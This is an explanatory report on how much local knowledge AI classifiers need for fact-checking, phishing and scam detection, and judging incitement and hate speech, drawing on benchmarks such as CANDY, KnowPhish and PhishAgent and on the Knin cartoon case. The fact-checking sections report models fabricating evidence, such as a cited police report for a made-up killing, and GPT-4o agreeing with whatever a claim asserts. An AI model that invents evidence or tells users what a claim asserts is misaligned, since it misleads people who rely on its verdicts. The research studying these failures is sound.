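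Most safeguard models have no "unclear" label, and a developer who used GPT-4o as a classifier would have to decide whether to pass or flag the statements it called unclear. If GPT-4o had only the statements, as in the first condition, passing the unclear ones would catch 170 of the 300 false statements and wrongly flag 5 of the 300 true ones. Flagging them would catch 279 false statements but wrongly flag 80 true ones. With Wikipedia, the two options differ more. Passing unclear statements would catch 113 false statements and wrongly flag 3 true ones, while flagging them would catch 296 and wrongly flag 216.

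Abstention can also reverse the ranking of models. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages, which fact-checkers had judged between 2007 and 2024. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict", and the researchers counted partly false and misleading claims as false. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so the 73% must refer only to the rest. The third column of figures below gives the share of all claims that each model judged correctly, which is its accuracy multiplied by the share of claims it answered.

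| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on verdicts given | Right verdicts, share of all claims | Accuracy on claims stated as fact | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
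| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% | 43.2% | 60.9% |

The scoring rule of Coelho and colleagues would move GPT-4o from first place to third, behind its predecessor. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether someone is available to handle the claims the model declines to judge.

### Plausible claims about unfamiliar places

The paper's title comes from the last two columns of the table. All five models did worse on claims stated as fact than on claims expressed as opinion, by 10 to 19 points. One factual claim was that more than a quarter of young American adults are too fat for military service. One opinion was that a politician's health plan would "empower" governors to take away people's insurance. Saju and colleagues suggest that models judge claims partly by tone and plausibility. Flat statements about a number or an event often lack the cues that a loaded sentence gives. GPT-3.5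 Turbo sorted the claims into the two groups, and a manual check of 50 found two mistakes.

The paper's sample verdicts on three claims show how this affects local facts. All five models correctly rejected a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must therefore come from a laboratory, a rumour debated worldwide. Four models accepted a false Indonesian claim that the convenience-store chain Alfamart was giving away 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19, and GPT-4o gave no verdict. A true Serbian claim said that the country's farm exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier. Two models labelled it false, two gave no verdict, and only Mixtral, the least accurate of the five overall, got it right. Three examples are too few to establish error rates, but the wording of the Alfamart and export claims doesn't show whether they are true.

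Error rates also differed widely between languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo misjudged 50% of the Serbian claims, 46% of the Arabic and 42% of the Polish, but only 17% of the German and 13% of the Dutch. These figures combine language problems with missing facts, because a claim in Serbian is usually about Serbia. The topics and the proportion of true claims may also differ between languages. The test by Coelho and colleagues is better evidence about missing facts because its third condition checked whether the models could understand the statements.

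When a model has no knowledge of an event, it may invent evidence that the event took place. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documented this using about 20,000 Chinese claims, roughly half of them false, from rumour-refutation sites and news agencies. One false claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. Baichuan4-Turbo, a Chinese model, replied that the case was real, referred to a police report, and said the authorities had confirmed the number of victims. The police had investigated and found that no such case existed.

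Guo and colleagues had eleven models explain their verdicts on 2,000 claims each to see how common such replies were. Annotators found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations, and 91% of the flawed ones accompanied a wrong verdict. The most common flaw was fabricated evidence, with 1,703 cases. The researchers also checked 500 flawed explanations per model for plausible falsehoods, and in more than 60% of these explanations the model had accepted the falsehood as fact. This figure covers only flawed explanations, so it does not mean that models accept 60% of plausible falsehoods.

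The wording of the task greatly affected how often GPT-4o fabricated evidence. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which it had done so and turned each into a question, such as "Did the vaccine cause the illness?" Only 14% of the new replies contained fabrications. When they instead reversed each claim to say the event had not happened, 93% of the replies still contained fabrications, and 57% of the explanations changed to agree with the reversed claim. This suggests that GPT-4o tended to agree with whatever the claim asserted. Asking a question is an easy improvement, and some safeguard models already frame their task as a yes/no question. But it only makes the model less likely to invent facts and doesn't give it the correct ones.

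### Claims from before and after the cutoff

If outdated knowledge causes errors, models should do worse on claims made after their knowledge cutoff. Three tests compared claims from before and after the cutoff, and all three included GPT-4o.

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CANDY* | Accuracy | 86.2% | 76.2% |
| *RealFactBench* | F1, averaged over true and false | 0.70 | 0.49 |
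| *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* | Accuracy on verdicts given | 72.6% | 80.5% |

The *CANDY* result is typical of the models in that test, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 70.4% on average. A small human study within *CANDY* suggests that the later claims were not simply harder. Participants judged 70 claims from before November 2023 and 70 from after it. GPT-4o scored 78% on the first set and 71% on the second, while people working without help scored about the same on both (undergraduates, for example, got 71.7% and 72.3%). This is only a rough check, because the study had just three people in each group and GPT-4o's drop amounts to about five claims.

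*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the sharpest fall in performance, between claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 8% of the older claims and 29% of the newer ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.41 to −0.02. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models compared, declined least, from an F1 of 0.73 to 0.64. Yang and colleagues attribute its strong overall results partly to its recent release. Some of the older claims are about timeless facts, such as the most common human eye colour, which may exaggerate the difference between the periods.

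Saju and colleagues found the reverse. GPT-4o did better on later claims, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose even more, from 66% to 80%. They suggest that claims published after the cutoff may concern earlier events, that OpenAI may have updated its models with newer data after the stated date, or that the models may rely on style, which does not go out of date. A change in the proportion of true and false claims could also raise scores without any gain in knowledge.

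They then tested the first explanation on 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, using GPT-4o to pick out the claims that referred to events after each model's cutoff. When GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was right on 83.5% of these claims and 81.7% of the others. But it gave a verdict on only 917 of its 1,970 post-cutoff claims, so it judged about 39% of the 1,970 correctly.

Newer research explains why a claim's publication date is a poor guide to whether checking it requires new knowledge. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, collected 901 English claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in the professional fact-check. Depending on the model, the evidence was similar enough on all three of the study's measures for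 17% to 29% of the claims. Qwen3.5 had the highest figure, but its knowledge cutoff is unknown and may be later than some of the claims. GPT-4o Mini still reached 23% with a cutoff of October 2023, two years before the claims appeared.

One of these claims was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. It circulated in December 2025, but the event took place in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model could reject this by combining the older facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. The measures of similarity are imprecise, since the two that compared meaning matched human judgments on only 76% and 82% of a sample.

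Models may be able to judge an even larger share of invented claims without new facts. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test of a model on 240 AI-generated false claims about eight events it did not know about, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The model could judge 122 of the claims from general knowledge, but had no basis for a verdict on 108. It had no basis for judging 55% to 63% of the claims about each of four events, including the Olympics and the bridge collapse, compared with 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum had circulated since long before the model's knowledge cutoff.

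Before-and-after comparisons therefore tend to understate the cost of missing facts. Suppose a share k of the later claims needs only old knowledge, and the model judges those as well as it judges earlier claims. If its accuracy is A on earlier claims and B on all later ones, its accuracy on the claims that really need new facts is

(B − kA) / (1 − k).

For GPT-4o in *CANDY*, A is 86.2% and B is 76.2%, a drop of 10 points. If k is 23%, accuracy on claims that need new facts is about 73%. If k is 50%, it is about 66%, which is 20 points below A. Nobody has measured k for the Chinese claims, so these estimates only illustrate how large the effect could be.

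Models' answers also rarely include a warning that the information may be old. In *CANDY*, they mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. Only Yi-large's answers did so consistently, in more than 95% of cases. This again suggests that much depends on how developers train a model.

### Fact-checking with web search

A model that can search the web does not have to rely on old or sparse training data. In *RealFactBench*, web search raised the F1 of GPT-4o from 0.65 to 0.84 and that of Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, from 0.64 to 0.87. To save money, however, Yang and colleagues retested only the claims that the models had first misjudged. Search corrected 53% of those errors for GPT-4o and 60% for Moonshot-V1. The true gain is probably smaller, because search might also have led the models to misjudge claims they had first judged correctly.

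*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared models using search with models relying on memory, on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Their score was F1 averaged over the six verdicts, where random guessing would get at most about 0.17. From memory, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models did not consistently do better. Where they did, the average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. One would expect longer reasoning to help little if the main problem is missing information.

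Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but two Gemini models did worse with search than the standard versions did without it. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, which suggests that they made little use of search.

DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the ones that best matched the claim. This was by far the most effective method, with the best model reaching 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the top six summaries included the one for the claim being tested. As with the supplied articles in the test by Coelho and colleagues, the models mostly had to recognise an answer they had been given. This also explains part of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its replies. The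 results are encouraging for platforms dealing with old rumours that keep returning, but they are much weaker evidence of how well models would judge a rumour that nobody has checked.

*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that limited this shortcut by letting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search Google without results from PolitiFact. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still improved the verdicts when the only options were true and false, but performance on the six-point scale remained low and inconsistent. Other fact-checking sites may have covered some of the same claims, so the test did not fully separate finding evidence from finding a published verdict.

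The hardest test of search is on claims that no model could have checked from memory. He and colleagues isolated 154 such claims and gave all six models Google search to label each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 averaged over the three verdicts, at 0.56, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.52. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64%. Since 105 of the 154 claims were false, a system that always answered "refuted" would have been more accurate than any of the models, at 68%. But it would also have rejected every true claim, so its average F1 would be only 0.27. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may search better.

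The PolitiFact tests cover claims from one country, and the 901 claims from 2025 are all in English. Fact-checkers and news sites have written a great deal about such claims, so a search engine can usually find something relevant. The *CANDY* study offers a little evidence on Chinese claims. For claims after the cutoff, participants who used GPT-4o with web search scored between 77% and 87%, depending on their education, compared with 74% to 83% for those who used GPT-4o without it. But China also has large rumour-refutation sites that a search engine can find. None of these tests measures how much open web search would help with the African statements on which the models did worst, for which there may be few or no pages that could settle a claim.

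## What does a scam detector need to know about a place?

Many scams can be checked against a fact that somebody certainly has, but getting that fact to the detector is difficult. For example, a bank knows its own web address, and a toll operator knows which number it sends bills from. By contrast, there may be no page that confirms or refutes a rumour about a little-reported event.

Some scams can be recognized without local knowledge, including many messages that demand secrecy or payment in gift cards. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, messages that offer $50 million and fame for joining the Illuminati in return for an upfront fee. Other scams closely imitate a real institution. "We could not deliver your parcel, choose a new time here" is an ordinary notice if the link leads to the postal service, but probably a scam if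 it leads anywhere else.

Even experts often can't tell from the text alone whether a message is a scam. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, labelled 2,742 items as scam, clean or uncertain. They used "uncertain" for items that annotators could not judge without outside information, such as the sender's address or details about a link. The label applied to 802 items (29%) and to 33% of another 59,991 items from a security company. The share among everyday messages is probably lower, because many of the 2,742 items came from Reddit users who already suspected a scam.

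Another 857 items came from people the researchers had asked for screenshots of legitimate messages. Annotators labelled 279 of these as scams. Either many participants sent the wrong kind of message, or the annotators mistook genuine messages for scams.

### Checking a page against a list of real addresses

A phishing page imitates an organisation's website to collect passwords or card details. One way to detect it uses a brand knowledge base, a list that links organisations to their real logos, names and web addresses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, set out the procedure. The detector first works out from the logo or text which organisation the page claims to be. It then looks up that organisation's domains (a domain is the part of a web address that its owner registers) and flags the page if its own domain is not among them. For a page w, the rule is:

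flag w if b(w) is on the list and domain(w) ∉ D(b(w)); otherwise pass w,

where b(w) is the organisation that the page claims to be and D(b) is the set of domains recorded for organisation b. A scammer can copy the logo and write flawless text, but can't normally put the page on the bank's own domain.

The rule fails differently depending on what the list lacks. Suppose a regional bank hosts its main website on one domain and takes card payments on another.

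| What the list contains | Imitation on an unrelated domain | Bank's main site | Bank's payment site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bank | Passes (false negative) | Passes | Passes |
| The bank and its main domain | Flagged | Passes | Flagged (false positive) |
| The bank and both domains | Flagged | Passes | Passes |

Adding the bank with only one of its domains therefore stops the imitation but blocks real customers from paying.

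The list is also useless if the detector does not recognise whom a page imitates. Let c be the share of phishing pages that imitate a listed organisation, and r the share of those for which the detector recognises the organisation. The detector catches c × r of all phishing pages. If c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, it catches 40%. Extending the list until c is 0.9 would raise this to 72%, provided the detector recognises the new organisations as often as the old ones.

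### How KnowPhish built its list

Earlier detectors relied on short, hand-compiled lists of organisations. Phishpedia, which matches logos, had 277 on its list. Li and colleagues compared two collections of phishing pages and found that a list of past targets quickly becomes incomplete. Of the 391 organisations imitated in the later collection, only 118 had appeared in the earlier one. The industries had changed much less, with banks, telephone companies and postal services common in both.

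The researchers therefore collected every organisation in the commonly imitated industries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also added organisations with popular websites from broader categories, because Wikidata can be vague about what a company does. For example, it listed Singtel, a Singaporean telephone company, only under labels such as "business" and "public company". The final list had about 20,000 organisations.

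For each organisation, the researchers gathered alternative names, several versions of the logo, and any additional domains. They looked for domains registered to the same owner and added those of parent companies and subsidiaries. But registration records listed an owner for at most 27% of the popular domains they checked, so they missed many additional domains.

In a test on 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 genuine ones, Phishpedia caught 40% of the phishing pages with its original list and 73% with the KnowPhish list. The detector was the same, so the gain came from the list, though part of it may be due to the extra logos rather than the extra organisations. The share of genuine pages flagged also rose, from about 0.3% to 1.2%. Li and colleagues then built their own detector, which also uses a language model to read the page's text. It caught 87% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged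 97 genuine ones, or 1.9%.

Domains missing from the list caused 43% of the detector's 97 false positives, and another 45% arose because it matched a page to the wrong organisation. Of the 655 phishing pages that it missed, about 16% imitated organisations absent from the list, including Bank Promerica and Minnesota's unemployment insurance. In 54% of the misses, the detector recognised no organisation, sometimes because the page used a version of the logo that the list lacked. In the remaining 30%, it did not detect that the page was asking for login details. Gaps in the list were a major source of error, but the figures do not show exactly how many misses they caused.

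A better language model could not fill those gaps. In a separate check, GPT-4 named the right organisation for 86% of pages and the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B for 62%, but the detector caught nearly the same share of phishing pages with each (86% with GPT-4 and 85% with LLaMA-2-7B). Li and colleagues explain that some of GPT-4's extra correct answers matched nothing on the list.

### Testing the detectors on pages from Singapore

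Li and colleagues also ran their detector on 10,000 pages from Singapore's web traffic. It flagged 699, of which 681 were phishing, and it recognised imitations of local institutions such as DBS Bank and SingPost. The researchers checked only the flagged pages, so they couldn't tell how many phishing pages it had missed.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PhishAgent*, found 3,936 phishing pages in the Singaporean data with a newer system, so the KnowPhish detector had caught at most about 17% of them. They also labelled 500 phishing and 500 genuine pages from Singapore and compared results on these with results on 4,000 international pages, half of them phishing. The last two columns of the table follow from their reported accuracy and recall.

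| Detector | Source of facts | Phishing caught, international | Phishing caught, Singapore | Genuine pages flagged, international | Genuine pages flagged, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | List of 277 organisations | 37% | 5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| KnowPhish detector | List of about 20,000 | 85% | 31% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Stored knowledge only | 98% | 80% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| PhishAgent | List of about 20,000 and web search | 97% | 93% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

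GPT-4o made both kinds of error more often on the Singaporean pages, as expected if it recalls less about local organisations and their websites. English is Singapore's main working language, so language is unlikely to explain most of the difference. But the researchers did not sort the errors by cause, and some Singaporean phishing pages imitated obscure software companies instead of local institutions. The results therefore show a weakness on little-known targets in general, including local institutions.

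PhishAgent did well in both places because it could look up organisations that neither the list nor the model knew. It searches the web for the organisation's name and for the page's own domain. It passes a page whose domain appears in the results or on the list, and flags a page if the organisation is known but the domain is not. Without the domain search, the system flagged about 31% of genuine international pages instead of 5%. Removing the 20,000-organisation list raised false positives only to about 7% and left the share of phishing caught unchanged. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison only on the international pages, where a list of local organisations should matter least.

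Checking whether a page appears in search results works because most phishing pages disappear before search engines index them. But a search result is weaker evidence than a bank's own record of its domains. The check could wrongly flag a small credit union's new website that hasn't been indexed yet, and it would pass a phishing page that stayed online long enough to appear in the results.

### Listed organisations that the detector fails to recognise

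A longer list helps less when a detector often fails to recognise the organisations on it. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested Phishpedia on 19,131 phishing pages from 2024 that imitated 253 organisations. Its list covered only 53 of them. Adding 190 more left only ten uncovered, but raised the share of pages caught only from 35% to 43%. Since the list was then nearly complete, the detector must have recognised only about 43% of the pages that imitated a listed organisation. In 96% of the remaining misses, the logo on the page was not similar enough to any on the list to count as a match.

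The extra entries reduced the number of genuine sites flagged from six to three out of 243. The remaining three errors involved parent companies and their subsidiaries, whose pages may carry each other's logos.

Language models can avoid the logo problem by reading the whole page. GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the same phishing pages without a list, flagged seven of the 243 genuine sites and was uncertain about 54. Its explanations for all seven false positives included a request for personal data, a suspicious address and a mismatch between parts of the page. Ji and Kim attribute such errors partly to limited brand knowledge. For example, a bank's unusual second domain looks suspicious to a model that lacks the information that the bank owns it.

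Scammers can also leave out the logo. *PhishGen* (2026) reports that Phishpedia, tested on phishing pages generated by language models, caught about 87% of the imitations of Facebook and Amazon but only 15.5% of all pages. Most pages named the organisation in their text, but only 18% reproduced its logo. More records of real domains would not have helped with pages where the detector found no logo to match.

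Records of an organisation's appearance also go out of date. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026), which presents a detector that compares how pages look, warns that if a bank redesigned its login page, the detector would produce a burst of false positives until someone updated the reference images. The paper recommends updating them whenever an organisation changes its design, not on a fixed schedule. Someone has to notice the change, which is harder for thousands of regional banks than for a few global companies. According to *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025), Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by using brand recognition to collect the addresses an organisation might use and to account for changes in its logo or web presence.

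*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) proposes a detector that doesn't use reference lists, arguing that systems that rely on them are too expensive and complex for many users. But such a detector can only work if phishing pages differ from genuine ones in more than who owns them. If a scammer copies a bank's page exactly, the domain may be the only difference.

### Wording and facts in text messages

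A scam text gives a detector less information than a web page does. Lu and colleagues gathered 175,430 scam conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four language models whether each text looked like a scam, and used ordinary conversations from the Alexa Topical Chat collection as harmless examples.

LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8%, and its interface blocked almost 4% from being judged because of content such as profanity. Mistral Fraud, a model fine-tuned on artificial transcripts of fraud, had the highest false positive rate, at 60.2%. The other three models had relatively few false positives.

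The models were good at detecting fake postal and toll notices, although none checked where a link led. This was probably because scammers reuse the same scripts. The largest group of postal scams had an average text similarity of 96%, and most of these messages imitated well-known services such as USPS and Royal Mail. A model may also have memorised the real web addresses of such services. The harmless conversations included no genuine delivery notices or toll bills, so the test didn't measure whether the models would have flagged those too. A model that labelled every postal message a scam would have scored perfectly on postal scams, with almost no false positives.

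The models were worst at "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person, starts a friendly conversation, and asks for money much later. A list of real banks and tax offices would not help detect these scams, because the opening message doesn't imitate an institution and the harm comes from what the sender plans to do.

Wording also explains the results in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026), which describes a system designed to look up confirmed scams and organisations' policies before judging a message. A policy that a bank never sends links by text message, for example, would be a valuable local fact. In the paper's test, retrieval reduced ChatGPT-4's false positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of scams it missed from 7.3% to 5.8%. However, the test retrieved only scam messages labelled with warning signs such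 as "urgent language" and "account lock threat". The published samples have placeholders such as "FAKE LINK" instead of web addresses, so there was no address to check. If the test messages contained the same placeholder, it would have revealed which ones were scams.

Even the lower false positive rate would be a problem in practice. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were scams, the system would catch 94 of them and flag about 347 genuine messages. Lu and colleagues note that working spam filters usually keep both error rates below 1%.

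Topcuoglu and colleagues compared the two kinds of help. One prompt listed common signs of a scam, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment, and another included ratings of the links in the message. The researchers treated the 10,000 most popular domains as likely safe and took scores for the rest from ScamAdviser, which estimates how trustworthy a website is. The table gives the share of the 2,742 items that each model labelled correctly as scam, clean or uncertain.

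| Model | Plain prompt | With common signs | With link ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 63% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 61% | 53% |

Link ratings cut the number of items GPT-4o labelled as scams from about 1,730 to about 800. A larger share of these labels were right (80% instead of 66%), but the model caught only 49% of the scams instead of 88%.

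Facts about links may still be useful despite these results. A trust score estimates a website's reputation but doesn't show whether a particular bank owns it. Treating popular domains as safe is also risky, because many scam messages send people to WhatsApp or Telegram. Annotators marked items "uncertain" when they lacked outside information, so a model that correctly used a rating to identify one of those items as a scam would have lost a point. The study also used older models, and newer ones may use ratings better.

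Learning the wording of past scams also has limits. Topcuoglu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 of their examples. It correctly labelled 59% of the test items from the same collection, but only 39% of the security company's items. Llama 3.1 70B, without this training, got 60% of the company's items right.

*ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a system that lets GPT-4 gather facts about a website by choosing among nine tools, including web search, posts by other users, and records of who registered a domain and when. It classified English-language websites of four scam types with 97.2% accuracy, and online shops in English, German and Japanese with 99.3%. It outperformed simpler systems based on language models, which suggests that the lookups helped. But its prompt also listed common signs of scam websites, such as very low prices, so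 its accuracy reflects both those signs and the facts it looked up. The tests in three languages also reveal little about how well it handles regional institutions, because a shop can be fraudulent without imitating one.

National services such as Singapore's ScamShield hold local records that could supply some of the missing facts, depending on what those records contain. A list of reported scam links can stop a scam only after someone has reported it, and many reports never reach such lists. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 security tools, had never analysed 22,344 of the 31,288 links that Lu and colleagues extracted from scam messages. At least one tool had flagged about 10% of all the links, although some of the unflagged links led to ordinary services such as WhatsApp. A list of the addresses and phone numbers that banks, toll operators and tax offices use could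 expose the first message of a new scam. It would also let a detector pass a genuine toll bill that reads exactly like a fake one.

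## What does a detector of incitement and hate need to know about a place?

Whether a post incites violence depends on who is speaking, to whom, and amid what tension, so no single record can settle it the way a list of a bank's web addresses can often settle a scam case. Suppose someone writes "Remember what happened at the bridge." If the local rowing club won a race there, the post is a fond memory. If one ethnic group massacred another there, it may be a threat, and a more serious one if it comes from a militia leader in the week before an election.

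### The Rabat test and dangerous speech

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It also protects free expression, so courts need a way to separate incitement from speech that is merely offensive. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, adopted a plan of action that includes a test for this. The United Nations text lists six elements for a court to weigh before it treats a statement as a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and the likelihood of harm. In OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013), which contains the plan, the High Commissioner for Human Rights adds that each case depends on circumstances such as "local conditions, history, cultural and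 political tensions".

Susan Benesch arrived at a similar list in a different way. She noticed that political leaders in many countries had used very similar language in the months and years before mass violence, and she founded the Dangerous Speech Project to study it. The project defines dangerous speech as any expression that can make its audience more likely to commit or condone violence against another group. It considers five elements: the message, speaker, audience, context and medium.

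The table combines the two lists and shows where a reviewer, or a classifier, would have to look for each element.

| Element | Used in | What a reviewer has to find out | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and form (message) | Both | How direct and provocative the words are | Mostly in the text |
| Context | Both | Past violence, present disputes, what has just happened | Outside the text, largely in local facts |
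| Speaker | Both | The speaker's position and standing with the audience | Outside the text; an office is a fact, influence is partly a judgement |
| Audience | Dangerous speech; Rabat covers it under other elements | Whether people are already afraid, and whether they could act | Outside the text; part fact, part judgement |
| Extent (medium) | Both | How many people it reached, and whether they have other sources of news | The platform's own data and local facts |
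| Intent | Rabat | Whether the speaker meant to promote hatred | An inference from text and circumstances |
| Likelihood | Rabat | Whether the speech would probably lead to action | A forecast based on everything else |

A classifier that receives only the text has most of the information in the first row and little of the rest. Some gaps are easy to fill. For example, a platform already has each account's follower count, and a developer could include it with the post. It is harder to determine whether a town is close to violence, because no office publishes the answer and informed people may disagree about it.

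According to the Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide, only two of the five elements are always necessary, inflammatory content and a susceptible audience, so at least one necessary element always lies outside the text. The guide rejects lists of dangerous words because the same words can be inflammatory in one setting and benign in another. It describes recurring patterns, such as comparing people to vermin or claiming that the other group is about to attack, but a pattern alone does not make a message dangerous.

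Fact-checking is also less useful for detecting dangerous speech than for detecting misinformation. Dangerous speech is often false, but according to the guide, it can be just as effective when it is accurate. A message that armed men from the next valley are on the road could save lives if it is true, but it could also start a massacre whether or not it is true.

The guide's main historical example is the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which broadcast against the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. An international tribunal convicted two of its executives, but much of the trial concerned ambiguous language rather than explicit calls to kill. According to the guide, speech tends to be coded in the months or years before violence and becomes explicit just before it starts. A classifier that relies on wording would therefore work best just before the violence, when there is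 least time to act.

### The Knin cartoon

Hate speech rules usually require less than the Rabat test. They prohibit attacking people for their ethnicity, religion or a similar trait, even if violence is unlikely. But a detector still needs to know whom a post attacks, and sometimes that requires knowing about a local event.

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. In it, rats take over the city of Knin and persecute its people until a piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor. The rats disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs by name. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision explains why it was nevertheless about them. (The Board is a body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them.)

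Knin was the capital of a self-declared Serb state during the Croatian war of 1991 to 1995. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, so a picture of a tractor can humiliate or threaten Serbs. Čavoglave is the home village of the singer of Thompson, a band known for an anti-Serb war song. The song the rats sing commemorates a Serb leader from the Second World War.

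These facts are decades old, and the video names both places. A model that learned the facts in training could therefore work out who the rats are without a lookup, although it would have to connect several clues.

Users reported the video 397 times. Meta told the Board that about 40 decisions by human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, had found no violation. The Board inferred from the pattern of decisions that the reviewers had read the hate speech rule as covering only explicit comparisons between a group and animals. Under that reading, a reviewer could have known what the tractor meant and still passed the post. Meta tells its reviewers to apply the letter of a rule and not to assess intent, and its own policy staff at first thought that the rule did not cover groups identified by implication. The Board did not find that the reviewers had missed the reference, and comments under the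 video show that ordinary viewers understood it.

The decision is therefore better evidence of an unclear rule than of a missing fact. A classifier would need the history and a rule that lets it use that history. The Board asked Meta to state that the rule covers implicit references that people would reasonably understand. That wording makes the rule depend on local knowledge, because whether people understand a reference depends on what they know about the place.

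Once reviewers had found the post harmless a certain number of times, Meta's system automatically rejected further reports, which made the error harder to correct. No reviewer sent the post to a specialist team, although it drew more than 380,000 views. Meta removed it only in late January 2022, after the Board took up the case.

Even then, Meta and the Board disagreed about whether the video was a threat. Meta wanted a more overt link between the rats and the violent displacement of Serbs. The Board held that the tractor supplied this link because the expulsion is widely known in Croatia. Drawing on the Rabat elements, it noted the recent war, a rise in physical attacks on Serbs in Croatia, and the page's 50,000 followers and reputation for anti-Serb sentiment. The Board did not expect imminent harm, which it read the Rabat test as requiring before a state restricts speech, but it ordered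 removal because a company may apply a lower standard. Since Meta and the Board already had the same facts, another lookup would not have resolved their disagreement.

### When background knowledge helps and when it hurts

Researchers have tried to give classifiers some of the background knowledge that a Croatian viewer of the Knin video would have. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note on each post. They converted the post and the note into two lists of numbers, joined the lists, and trained a small classifier on the result. They did not mention hate speech in the prompt, so that the note would be less likely to give away the label.

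They used 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups and 10,995 memes. Most of the hate in the tweets is implicit, and half of the memes are misogynous. The scores in the table are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category.

| Background given to the classifier | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: type of implicit hate | Memes: misogynous or not |
|---|---|---|---|
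| None | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia descriptions of named people, places and things | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Note written by Gemini | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemini judges directly, without the classifier | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The Wikipedia result conflicts with earlier work. The method finds names in a post and adds the first two sentences of the Wikipedia article for each. According to Brook and Markov, Lin (2022), in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, found that this raised macro F1 by 10 points for deciding whether a tweet was hateful but lowered it by 11 points for identifying the type of hate. When Brook and Markov repeated the method, both scores fell. The 10-point gain is therefore weak support for this kind of lookup. For the Knin video, the added sentences might identify Knin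 as a Croatian town without mentioning Operation Storm, and they would not explain the tractor.

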